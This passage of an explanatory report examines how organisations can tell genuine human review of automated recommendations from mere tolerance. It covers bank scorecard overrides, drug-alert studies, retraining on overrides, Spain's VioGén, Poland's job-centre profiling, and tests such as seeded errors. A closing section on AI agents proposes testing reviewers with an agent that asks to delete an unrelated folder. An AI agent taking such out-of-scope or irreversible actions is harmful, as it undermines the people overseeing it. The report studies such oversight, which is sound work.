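| Cause | Overrides | What the reviewers found | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system was wrong | 6 | It had the right data but counted joint loans twice | Correct the calculation and rescore recent applicants |
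| It lacked information the person had | 14 | Applicants had jobs too new for the credit data | Add a field for recent payslips |
| Policy or resources ruled its advice out | 8 | It recommended five-year loans, which the bank no longer offered | Update the list of products it can recommend |
| The person followed habit | 7 | Officers declined self-employed applicants, as they had before the scorecard could assess them | Show officers how such applicants have repaid |
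| The person was wrong | 5 | Officers mistook take-home pay for gross pay | Relabel the screen and coach the officers |

Under the old SR 11-7 guidance, a high override rate often meant that the model needed work. But only six of the bank's 40 overrides came from a fault in the scoring. Another 22 call for better data or an updated product list, and the last 12 mainly call for changes in how the officers work. If the bank retrained the scorecard on all 40, those 12 would make it mark down self-employed applicants and misjudge pay.

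Reviewers can find most causes of overrides by comparing the information the system had with the information in the file, then asking whether anyone could have followed the recommendation. Habit is harder to identify from a single case, but it becomes visible when an officer repeatedly makes the same override, whatever the file contains. Reviewers should blame the officer only if they can point to a mistake, such as a misread figure, and they need an "unknown" category for overrides nobody can explain.

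*Learning from Disagreement*, the April 2026 framework for doctors' overrides, also has five categories, but one is for clinicians who accept the advice in principle yet lack the skill or confidence to carry it out. Its example is a nurse practitioner who has never started anyone on a particular heart failure drug and so refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The screen could help by confirming that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within the safe range and by setting out a dosing schedule.

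Knowing why an officer disagreed does not show that the officer was right. Suppose the scorecard gave each of the 14 applicants with new jobs an 8% chance of default. Even if the new jobs made no difference, the chance that none of the 14 would default is 0.92¹⁴, or about 31%, so a perfect repayment record would be weak evidence that the officers were right. With 36 such loans, the chance falls to 5%. The bank would need almost three months to make that many loans and another year to see the repayments.

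A bank can confirm that the loans were double-counted without waiting for outcomes, because the error is visible in the file. It can therefore fix faulty calculations and missing data within weeks, and use the slow comparison with outcomes only for disagreements about judgement.

### What prescribing alerts show

Researchers have studied drug alerts for about two decades and found that doctors override many of them. *Learning from Disagreement* cites a systematic review in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Slight and colleagues studied Harvard-linked practices that had already removed many unimportant alerts, and doctors there still overrode 60% of the rest.

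Slight and colleagues later read the patients' records and judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about a fifth to serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

An average of this kind can hide enormous differences between types of alert. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts in outpatient care and judged 53% of overrides appropriate. But the figure was 92% for allergy alerts and only 12% for recommendations about patients' kidneys, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. The allergy rules evidently needed repair. The kidney advice was usually right, so a hospital that switched it off because doctors kept rejecting it would have removed a useful protection. (These are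 reviewers' opinions of written records, and they don't show what happened to the patients.)

It can be hard to tell whether an override reflects information or habit, as a newer set of alerts shows. One health system warned doctors who were about to prescribe certain anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024, of which doctors overrode 882, or 37%. The rate was 4% in the emergency department and 57% in rheumatology.

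Nearly all the overrides, 845 of the 882, involved patients who had taken this type of drug before. When the patient had no such history, doctors overrode only 37 of 949 alerts, or about 4%. Doctors may have known that the patients who had taken the drug before tolerated it well, which would be a good reason for an override, or they may have been renewing an old prescription without much thought. The counts would be the same either way, so the hospital would have to ask the doctors or follow up the patients to choose a remedy.

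Habitual overrides can also begin with a fault in the system. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that after enough false alarms, doctors dismiss alerts automatically and miss the true ones. Telling doctors to pay attention would achieve little while the false alarms continued. The study looks for evidence that a patient has already tolerated the drug, so that the hospital can identify needless warnings.

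Sometimes the advice is sound but reaches the wrong person or comes too early. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new patient's usual medicines. It appeared when doctors opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. A similar alert appeared when an outpatient doctor who was not treating the patient in hospital opened the record. Fixing these faults requires changing who sees the alert and when, but not the medical rule.

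### Angry comments and broken alerts

A student researcher reading through overrides at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed that some of the comments were furious. Doctors had typed them into a box intended for audits, and the people who maintained the alerts did not normally see them. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports a systematic investigation of such complaints.

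The researchers examined the 120 rules, out of 282 in use, that had received at least ten comments between May 2015 and March 2017. For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second reviewer then assessed the findings. They classified 62 rules as broken, meaning that the alert had appeared at least once when, by the rule's own logic, it should not have. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the patient's chart.

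Together these 75 rules made up 27% of the rules in use. One misfire was enough to count a rule as broken, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. But nobody checked the 162 rules with few or no comments, so the true number of faulty rules could be higher.

The comments often led directly to the fault. One alert warned doctors when a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A doctor replied, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). The alert was also appearing when the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample, instead of the number the rule required. After the team corrected this, the number of these alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

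A second alert recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database filed carvedilol in a separate class. One doctor's comment was "you are stupid". A third alert recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, including those who only used it as eye drops. The team excluded the eye drops, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly. The fix was still right, but only measuring again could show that it had not relieved the doctors.

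Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to choose which rules to investigate first. A random 20 would have included about 12 faulty rules. The 20 rules with the highest share of alerts drawing a comment included only eight. Ranking the rules by how many of their comments contained angry words or punctuation identified 16, and a statistical classifier that took much more work to build identified 17. The comments averaged just 25 characters, so Partners chose an even simpler method and began emailing all of them to the alerts team every day, with the cranky ones highlighted.

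A machine-learned model usually has no single line that mishandles "hemolyzed" and that an engineer could find, as they could in a fixed rule. Some newer systems, however, contain parts that people can repair directly. For example, when a language model answers questions from a library of documents, FINOS recommends tracing its poorly rated answers back to gaps in the library.

### Turning overrides into training data

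When no single part is at fault, developers may want the model to learn from the overrides. *Learning from Disagreement* adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models in which people compare two answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Each comparison is a preference pair. An override also supplies one, because the doctor saw recommendation r and chose action a′ instead.

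The pair depends on the doctor's response. If the doctor accepts, the recommendation ranks above whatever the doctor would have done without advice. If the doctor rejects it, the doctor's own choice ranks higher, as long as the software recorded that choice. A modification is the most informative response. When the system suggests 10 mg and the doctor orders 5 mg, the developer learns that the drug was acceptable but the dose should have been lower.

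The framework gives each action a value R and assumes that people tend to choose the action with the higher value:

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The multiplier β depends on κ, the doctor's skill in the relevant field, which runs from 0 to 1:

β = β₀ + β₁κ

If β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2.5 and the better of two treatments leads by one point, a doctor with a skill of 0.2 would choose it 73% of the time, and a doctor with a skill of 0.9 would choose it 94% of the time. The more skilled doctor's choice is better evidence, so the training gives it more weight.

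The weighting is meant to stop the system from dropping advice that is correct but difficult. For example, 35 of 50 doctors declined the heart failure drug because they were unsure how to manage it, so the drug would lose a plain vote by 35 to 15. If the 35 have a skill of 0.2 and the other 15 a skill of 0.9, their weights are 1.0 and 2.75, and the drug wins by 41.25 to 35. With β₁ at 0.4, however, the weights would be 0.58 and 0.86, and the drug would lose by 20.3 to 12.9. The developer's choice of β₁ can therefore reverse the result drawn from the same 50 decisions.

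The software has to estimate the doctors' skill ratings because it isn't given them. It starts with provisional treatment values and rates each doctor by how well those values predict the doctor's choices. Then it holds the ratings fixed, recalculates the values with more weight on the highly rated doctors, and repeats both steps. Under the proposed schedule, the software updates the skill ratings weekly and the treatment values monthly, and does a full recalculation every quarter.

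*Learning from Disagreement* acknowledges an obvious weakness in this procedure. A doctor earns a high rating by agreeing with the model, so a specialist who correctly disagrees with a bad model may look unskilled and lose influence over it. As a safeguard, the framework has developers test the finished model on separate cases with known outcomes. If the actions it recommends are associated with worse results, they reject it and start again.

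Even that test can mislead, because a patient who goes to hospital after a referral may have been sicker to begin with, in which case the referral did no harm. The framework therefore requires expertise in separating cause from coincidence, but does not work out the methods.

Developers have already used preference pairs to train language models, but the design's additions for medicine do not yet have a track record. Altitude's staff have published no results on whether weighting by skill improves recommendations or whether software can sort overrides correctly by cause. They also have not shown that the estimates of treatment values, skill ratings and causes will stabilise when each depends on the other two.

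### How retraining on overrides can backfire

A model trained on overrides learns whatever staff do consistently, including what they do out of prejudice. A bail tool retrained on the decisions of Kentucky's judges, for example, would probably have learned much of the racial gap that their overrides added. Giving more weight to skilled people does not solve this, because if they share a bias, the model learns it faster.

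*Learning from Disagreement* includes no fairness constraint and says that one is necessary before anyone uses the method at scale. Before releasing any retrained model, an organisation can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and compare their recommendations for each group of people. It should also compare these recommendations with a source independent of its own staff, such as a national guideline or decisions from another site.

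The most vocal users are also a poor guide to what needs fixing. At Partners, choosing rules by the share of their alerts that drew a comment was a worse way to find faulty ones than choosing at random. If one loan officer writes 60 of a month's 100 complaints, a model trained on complaints will mostly learn that officer's opinions. The bank can limit this by counting how many different people report a problem and by including a random sample of overrides from officers who never comment.

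Managers who aim for fewer overrides may not get better decisions, because a model could reduce overrides by predicting what each person would have decided anyway. A bail tool that copied the judges perfectly would have had no overrides, but it would have repeated all their mistakes. Acceptances can also distort training. The framework gives the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Until the outcomes are known, the software counts each acceptance as an informed endorsement.

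Some of the damage may not show up in the system's records. For example, doctors at a clinic might have learned to avoid referring patients to cardiologists. If they kept overriding the system's referrals, the retrained model would recommend fewer. A few patients who need a cardiologist would then get no recommendation, leaving their doctors nothing to accept or override. Some of them would become seriously ill, but the data would show only that their heart disease got worse. Meanwhile, the low override rate would make the model seem well adapted to the clinic.

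To catch this, the clinic has to track what the system has stopped recommending. *Learning from Disagreement* suggests occasionally bringing back low-ranked recommendations and testing them on separate cases. An even simpler sign is a drift towards easier actions, such as more referrals and fewer new treatments.

The safest way to decide whose overrides should count for more is to use each reviewer's record on cases that someone else has checked. The framework allows experience or credentials as a stand-in, but neither years on the bench nor a law degree detectably improved bail judges' decisions. A short record also needs caution. One common statistical correction starts everyone at the team's average and lets the evidence move them away from it. If 60% of the team's checked overrides are right and the bank gives that average the weight of 20 cases, an officer's score is

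(right overrides + 12) / (checked overrides + 20)

An officer who was right in 8 of 10 checked overrides scores 67%, while one who was right in 80 of 100 scores 77%. Both were right 80% of the time, but the bank has much better evidence about the second. The bank should keep separate scores for different kinds of case, because an officer who judges new jobs well may be poor at spotting forged payslips. An override must count as right only if the documents, the outcome or an independent reviewer supported it. If it counts as right because the model agreed, the scores will again reward officers for agreeing with the model.

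### Keeping the loop going after launch

A retrained model may make different errors from the previous version, so it needs its own test before anyone relies on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends handling each update as a formal change, with a numbered version, tests chosen in advance, documented approval and a way to return to the old version. It also warns that a model can stay accurate overall while getting worse for one hospital or group of patients.

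Organisations can test an update by running it silently. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes this as letting a tool process live cases and logging its output without showing it to decision-makers. The bank could run its repaired scorecard this way for a month beside the old one, then examine the applicants whose scores differ. If the repair works, scores should change for most applicants with double-counted loans and for few others.

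It is unclear how many organisations do any of this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 clinical AI deployment studies found none that described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. The article does not name the review, its authors or its journal, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight.

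Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the finding, because a study may leave out arrangements that the hospital has in place. Evans (2026) notes that guidelines for writing up research can become a substitute for guidance on methods where none exists, and researchers who follow a checklist that doesn't ask about later oversight may not think to mention it. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were chosen at random and reported everything, finding no continuing oversight in any of them would be compatible with its presence at up to about a fifth of deployments.

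## How can a risk team tell correct use from mere tolerance?

To tell correct use from tolerance, a risk team has to find out whether staff override wrong recommendations much more often than right ones. The agreement rate can't show this, because it counts accepted recommendations the same way whether staff checked them or never read them. The team can get better evidence by planting errors, asking staff to decide before they see the recommendation, and having them work without the system for a while. Each test can mislead, so a conclusion should rest on at least two.

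### Two teams with the same agreement rate

Suppose two teams at the bank each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Each team overrides 50, so both have an agreement rate of 95%. Team A's overrides include 40 of the wrong recommendations, while team B's include only three.

| | Team A | Team B | Nobody overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
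| Right recommendations overridden | 10 of 950 | 47 of 950 | 0 of 950 |
| Errors left at the end | 20 | 94 | 50 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 6% | 0% |
| False-override rate | 1.1% | 4.9% | 0% |

Team B missed 47 of the system's errors and added 47 of its own, so the bank ended up with 94 errors, almost twice as many as the system makes alone. If the team had chosen its 50 overrides at random, it would have left about 95.

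The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a team overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of right ones. A risk team needs both, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by overriding everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines them into a single measure of how well people tell wrong recommendations from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

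The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Team A scores 0.84 − (−2.31), or 3.15, and team B scores −1.55 − (−1.65), or 0.10. A person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all would score 0. The car buyers who took advice from GPT-5.1 scored about 0.3.

One advantage of d′ is that it separates people's ability to spot errors from their willingness to act on them. A timid team with the same d′ as team A, overriding only when it was almost certain, might catch eight of the 50 errors and reverse no right recommendations. It would leave 42 errors, and its agreement rate of 99.2% would look like blind acceptance. That team needs encouragement or clearer authority, whereas team B needs training or better information. (The measure assumes that people's doubts about right and wrong recommendations both follow bell curves of the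 same width. It also breaks down when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts usually add half a case to each count first.)

Researchers who study appropriate reliance often use a different pair of measures, which require the person's own first decision. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switched their answer when they were wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people kept their answer when they were right at first and the system was wrong. When there are only two possible answers, relative self-reliance is the hit rate restricted to cases that the person would have got right unaided. This usefully leaves out errors that the person had no means of noticing.

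All these measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong. An organisation often can't find out, because it sees only the outcome of the decision it took. The best-known override figures from public services were published without that information, so they are much harder to interpret than they first appear.

### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spain's police use the VioGén system to assess the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the version introduced in 2019. An officer marks each of 35 warning signs as present or absent, and the software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much police protection the woman receives. Officers can change the level, but according to a widely quoted figure they keep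 the one the system assigned 95% of the time.

The 95% figure is weaker than its use suggests. The EDPS briefing on human oversight attributes it to an external audit, but the auditor, Eticas, took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona because the Interior Ministry never gave Eticas the data it had asked for. Eticas also gives two versions of the claim, that officers kept the score in 95% of cases and that 95% of officers chose not to alter it. Under the first version, every officer may have changed one score in 20, whereas the second means that almost all officers accepted every score. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the 2014 result as a share of cases, which is probably the correct reading.

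The 95% figure is also old, so it is weak evidence of how officers treat the current system. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about the system's development, says that three ministries began revising the risk forms in mid-2014. The police then switched to VioGén-2 in October 2024 and to a new protocol on 1 July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory.

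Even an up-to-date 95% figure would be hard to interpret, because the officers in Eticas's account could raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thought a score too high had to leave it alone, and the records would count that as agreement, so the 5% covers only scores that officers raised.

Raising a score also created work, because the police had to reassess women at higher risk sooner. They reassessed low-risk cases every 60 days, medium-risk cases every 30 days and extreme-risk cases within 72 hours. At the end of 2021, the system rated about 87% of nearly 70,000 active cases as low or unappreciated risk. Its designers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection. An officer who raised many scores would have strained a system designed for most women to stay in the bottom two levels.

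Eticas cites a 2020 observation that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload, but says it has no data on how this affected the women's protection. Its summary in the AI Incident Database adds that if officers lack clear instructions on when to intervene, women may receive different scores depending on which officer files the case.

None of this shows whether officers raised the right 5%. If the system had underestimated the danger to one woman in 20 and officers had raised exactly those women's scores, 95% agreement would have been correct use. Officers choosing at random would have left most of those women with too little protection. Comparing later assaults would not settle the question, because a raised score brings extra protection, which may prevent an assault. An auditor would do better to give experienced officers a sample of old files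 with the scores removed and see whether they pick out the same women.

### Polish job centres

The evidence on Poland's profiling tool for job seekers, used from 2014 to 2019, is more revealing because researchers asked staff what they did when they disagreed with it. An adviser interviewed each unemployed person using an electronic questionnaire, and the software scored the answers and suggested one of three profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, while those in profile III could not join most programmes. Unemployed people had no right to challenge the result.

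An adviser who changed a profile had to justify the change in the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, report ministry data showing that staff accepted 99.4% of the profiles in the first six months. Over that period, 51.7% of advisers changed none, and 32% of offices recorded no changes.

The figure for advisers sounds damning but adds little to the 99.4%. If every adviser were equally willing to make changes, at a rate of 0.6%, the chance of one making none in 110 interviews would be

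0.994¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

If each adviser had interviewed about 110 people, chance alone would have left half the advisers with no changes. The figure for offices is much stronger evidence, because an office that profiled 1,000 people with the same rate of changes would have had only about one chance in 400 of recording none. Many offices probably profiled more than that, so something about the offices must explain most of the zeros.

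The EDPS briefing suggests several causes: the heavy caseloads, thin guidance and disapproving managers already described, insufficient training, and a display that made it hard for advisers to judge whether a profile suited the person in front of them. The tool's purpose cannot have helped either. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the ministry had promoted it partly as a way to reduce the "subjectivity error" that arose when staff decided for themselves, so an adviser who changed a profile was putting back the judgement the tool was supposed to remove. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how far staff could oversee it, as did the mental habits that most research on over-reliance examines.

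In 2019 the researchers surveyed one randomly chosen adviser at each of 190 offices and asked how often they corrected a profile that seemed wrong to them:

| When the profile seemed wrong, the adviser corrected it | Share of advisers |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of the advisers therefore usually let a profile stand when they believed it was wrong. An agreement rate would count all these cases as support for the system. Advisers were describing their own behaviour, and some may have exaggerated how often they corrected a profile, so the true share could be higher. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections had probably become more common since the first six months.

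Many staff had a poor opinion of the tool. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of job centre staff called profiling useless in their everyday work. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the 44% to job centres rather than individual staff, and adds that 80% wanted the system changed. On either reading, many of the people who accepted nearly every profile had little faith in them.

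Staff at Poland's job centres had reason to doubt the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that it relied on unreliable data, a misapplied statistical model and a formula that its designers had fitted to their prior assumptions. A tool built this way was very unlikely to be right 99.4% of the time, so the job centres are a much clearer case of tolerance than Spain's police. The Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned the tool in 2019.

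### Planting errors

Seeding errors gives the risk team recommendations it knows to be wrong, which it usually lacks. Airports have a well-developed version of this called Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS briefing describes. The software inserts pictures of fictional weapons or other threats into the X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable intervals. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and the software then reveals whether it was a test. The EDPS checklist suggests something similar for automated decisions. It recommends recording how accurately and how fast staff respond, and testing only where nobody affected by the decisions could be harmed.

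The bank's software could recommend approving a loan for an invented applicant with three missed payments. If the officer approves the loan, the software cancels it before any money moves. The officer should find out afterwards, because people can learn from an error they have just missed.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose officers catch none of 20 seeded errors. Their true catch rate need not be zero. The highest rate c still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

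(1 − c)²⁰ = 0.05

which gives a c of about 14%. The bank can be fairly sure that its officers miss most errors of this kind, but it can't tell whether they miss all of them or six in seven. If they catch 16 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. With 80 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Twenty errors spread over ten officers are two each, far too few to compare individuals.

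Which errors the team plants matters as much as how many. Obvious errors make officers look better at checking than they are, and officers who learn that every fake applicant has a round salary will catch the fakes and nothing else. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which people monitoring recommendations were less likely to adjust those with larger errors than those with smaller ones, and tended to make smaller changes when they did adjust the larger errors. A fair test should therefore include large, small and subtle errors, preferably copied from mistakes the system has made.

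The frequency of tests can also distort the result. The EDPS briefing notes that people lose vigilance when obvious failures are rare. If one file in 20 is a test but the system errs in only one in 500, the tests will keep officers more alert than they would otherwise be. An organisation may welcome the extra alertness, but it can't treat the catch rate as a measure of ordinary performance.

The risk team must also track how often officers override correct recommendations. Officers who know they will be tested may reject anything unusual to be safe, which would lead them to catch more of the wrong recommendations but also override more of the correct ones. Checking a random sample of their overrides outside the tests would reveal this.

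An organisation occasionally gets the same evidence by accident. When a fault in Allegheny County's system produced wrong risk scores, the call screeners partly resisted them. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of that research, such resistance is more feasible when staff have training and experience in making decisions without the system. New staff who have only worked with a score may do worse on the same errors.

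### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Asking people to record a decision before they see the AI's recommendation reveals disagreements that their final decisions hide. Suppose a loan officer decides 200 files before seeing the scorecard's recommendations and disagrees with it on 40. Later checks show that the scorecard was right on 30 of those, and that the officer had switched to its recommendation on 28 of them after seeing it. The officer's first decision was right on the other 10, but the officer had switched on 8 of them.

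Relative AI reliance is high, at 28 out of 30 (93%), but relative self-reliance is only 2 out of 10 (20%). The officer gives way to the scorecard nearly as readily when right as when wrong. The officer corrects two of the scorecard's mistakes and adds two new ones, so the bank has as many errors as it would have had with no review. An ordinary log would have shown a 98% agreement rate, but not that the officer had at first disagreed with one recommendation in five.

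The EDPS briefing recommends this method for tasks that are not urgent, and mentions that some radiologists already work this way. The method has two weaknesses as a test. Writing down an answer before seeing the recommendation makes people think harder about the case and may make them more attached to their answer, so they may behave differently when nobody asks them to do it. Some people will type anything into the first box because they know a recommendation is coming. A risk team can spot this by comparing first answers with the same officer's decisions on files where no recommendation will follow. If the first answers are much less accurate, the officer isn't trying.

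Recording a first decision for every file would roughly double the work. A random 5% sample is enough to estimate how often people change their minds, provided they don't know which files are in it until they open them.

### Working without the system

The EDPS checklist also suggests periodically testing how staff decide without the system. A bank could hide the score on randomly chosen files, or have each team work without it for one week in ten, with a senior officer checking the decisions before they take effect. If officers do much worse on their own, they probably cannot judge the scorecard's output, and their agreement with it is little more than a formality.

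If instead their decisions hardly change, the officers may have been ignoring the scorecard all along, or they may have used it for so long that they now apply its rules from memory. To tell which, the bank can add files for which the scorecard and the old manual rules give different results, such as those of some self-employed applicants. Officers who approve the self-employed applicants that the scorecard would approve have learned from it, while those who decline them, as they did ten years ago, have been ignoring it.

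How people react to an outage can help show how much they use the system. If it fails for a morning and nobody reports the fault until lunchtime, few people can have been using it.

During a week without the score, officers may work more slowly and carefully because they know that someone is comparing results. The time of year also matters, because applicants in December differ from those in June. Randomly assigning each team a different week reduces the seasonal problem but does not stop officers from taking extra care.

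### Time per decision

The time an officer spends on a recommendation is the easiest evidence to collect, and it is good for ruling out that they read the file. Most people read about 240 words a minute, so a 400-word file takes around 100 seconds to read. An officer who typically opens and accepts a recommendation in 12 seconds has not read the file.

Spending ten minutes on a case does not show that an officer reviewed it carefully, because the officer may have been on the telephone. A quick decision can also be sound. The EDPS briefing notes that checking whether a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. Experts can also recognise routine cases at a glance, so a single minimum time for every kind of decision would penalise the best staff and encourage the rest to leave files open until the time had passed.

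Differences in how long one person spends on each case are more useful than averages. Someone who judges each case should take longer over difficult ones, such as applicants with scores close to the cut-off or with conflicting documents. If an officer spends 40 seconds on both clear and borderline cases, the content of the file is probably not affecting how the officer works. If an officer pauses for three minutes over a seeded error and then accepts it, the officer noticed a problem but did not act, which points to the same kind of reluctance as in the Polish job centres.

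### Override rates by difficulty and by person

If officers are using the system correctly, they should override it most often where it is weakest. The bank can group recommendations by, for example, how close the score was to the cut-off or how old the credit data were, and compare override rates between groups. If officers override 12% of recommendations based on old data and 1% of those based on new data, they are probably responding to a real weakness. A 4% rate in every group suggests habit or guesswork.

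The reliability of this test depends on how well difficulty is measured. The system's own confidence score is a convenient measure, but if officers can see it, they may override recommendations simply because the score is low. They would then miss errors in high-confidence recommendations. The experiment reported by Oxford Law Blogs gives further reason for caution, since its participants were least likely to step in where the errors were largest.

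Comparing people can show whether a team's overrides come from everyone or from one or two members, and whether some members never override. But a person with no overrides may just have had few cases, as in the Polish figures, so the bank should first calculate how many people would have none by chance. Comparing offices avoids much of that problem because an office has far more cases than a person. When a whole office never overrides, the most likely explanations are a local instruction, a manager's attitude or an unusual caseload, and an auditor can look into all three in a day's visit.

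### Asking the staff

The Polish survey revealed a gap between advisers' formal authority to override the system and their use of it because the researchers asked what advisers did when a profile seemed wrong. If the researchers had asked whether advisers could override the system, nearly all could truthfully have said yes.

Unlike counts and timings, interviews can explain such a gap. An interviewer might ask about the last recommendation the person thought was wrong, what they did about it, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. "I'd have had to explain it to my manager" and "I'd have missed my target" call for different remedies. Someone who cannot remember ever disagreeing may work with an excellent system or may never look at its output. The risk team can use seeded errors to find out which.

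Interview answers can be wrong because people forget or say what they think will keep them out of trouble. Staff who approve everything unread are unlikely to admit it to the department that audits them. They will be more candid with an outside interviewer who reports only totals, but the risk team should still check the answers against the log. If 60% of officers say they often override the scorecard and the logged override rate is 0.5%, either they are exaggerating or they are overriding it in ways the log does not record.

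### When staff work around the system

Staff may make their own decisions while appearing to use the system. They keep it open and enter what it requires, so the log records agreement with recommendations they didn't rely on.

Mere tolerance is most likely where people must use a tool they find impractical. A second article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a two-year study of a child welfare agency whose caseworkers were legally obliged to use algorithms to assess children's mental health needs, choose foster carers and set the carers' pay. The caseworkers had no statistical training, and the algorithms were frustrating to use because they often did not account for the agency's constraints. When the law requires staff to use a tool, usage will be close to 100% whatever they think of it, so usage figures cannot show who values the tool and who resents it.

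GISWatch found that job centres in Poland used the same software in different ways. Many advisers treated the computer's result as final. Others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and sometimes adjusted it to meet the unemployed person's expectations. An adviser who adjusted a profile to give someone access to training could be helping that person, but the ministry's statistics would not have shown what was wrong with the original profile.

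The same thing could happen in VioGén, where the officer who may raise the final score also fills in the 35 warning signs that produce it. An officer who fears for a woman's safety could mark a doubtful sign as present and get a higher score without overriding anything. The audit doesn't show how often this happens, but the possibility is another reason not to read the 95% as a measure of agreement.

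Workarounds tend to leave traces in the distribution of scores. Suppose the bank normally has about 100 applicants at each five-point step near its cut-off of 660. If one month it finds 60 between 655 and 659 and 140 between 660 and 664, somebody has probably been changing inputs to get applicants past the cut-off. The bank can then check edits to the inputs against the documents. Honest corrections should move scores in both directions, while edits meant to get round the system will mostly move them towards the result the officer wanted. Scores would not bunch like this if officers did not know how the score works, or if they kept their real assessments in a private spreadsheet, so the bank should also look at decisions made before anyone opened the recommendation.

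A workaround does not prove that the staff are at fault. If the documents support their edits, the system's data need correcting.

### Approving an agent's actions

Approval rates are especially hard to interpret for AI agents, which may ask permission before each step of a task. Suppose a programmer approves 97 of an agent's 100 requests in a day. Most were probably harmless, such as opening a file or running a test, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them. The rate could be just as high if the programmer had stopped reading after the tenth request.

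Many tools also let people turn approval requests off. The approval rate is then 100% by definition, yet the person may still be watching the agent and interrupting when it goes wrong. Someone who used to approve each step and now interrupts twice a day may be supervising better, because they can spend less attention on trivial steps and more on the few that matter. Interruptions are also ambiguous, since a person may stop an agent because it made a mistake, because it was slow or because they thought of a better idea.

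A risk team can learn more by sorting actions by the harm they could do. It should count how many irreversible actions, such as deleting records or messaging a customer, happened before a person had seen them. The team can also use seeded errors in a test copy of the system. For example, the agent could ask to delete a folder unrelated to its task, and the software would block the deletion whatever the person answered. If the agent's requests for approval were switched off, the team would test whether the person interrupts it in time.

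### Why override targets backfire

A minimum override rate, which managers might set to prevent rubber-stamping, doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Teams A and B would both meet a 5% minimum, although one removed most of the system's errors and the other nearly doubled them.

A minimum override rate does more damage as the system improves. Suppose the bank repairs its scorecard so that only 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, but keeps the 5% minimum. Even officers with perfect judgement would have to override 40 right recommendations as well as the 10 wrong ones. This would produce 40 errors, compared with 10 if they had accepted every recommendation. A maximum can stop officers from correcting errors. If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the bank allows overrides of only 2%, at least 30 errors will remain however skilled the officers are.

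Officers given a target for overrides will look for the easiest way to meet it. They can override cases where little is at stake, or reject a recommendation and quietly reinstate it the next day. A rush of overrides in the last week of each month is a good sign of this. Targets for the volume of work discourage overrides instead, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

The law can create a similar incentive. In Colorado, evidence that a decision went against the system's output helps an organisation show that the output did not determine the decision. That makes sense when the override was genuine, but an employer could adjust its tool to recommend interviews for almost everyone, so that nearly every rejection would count as a departure from the output. Or it could tell recruiters to reverse a few recommendations each week. The people rejected in those reversals would lose their chance of a job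 just so that the employer had overrides on record.

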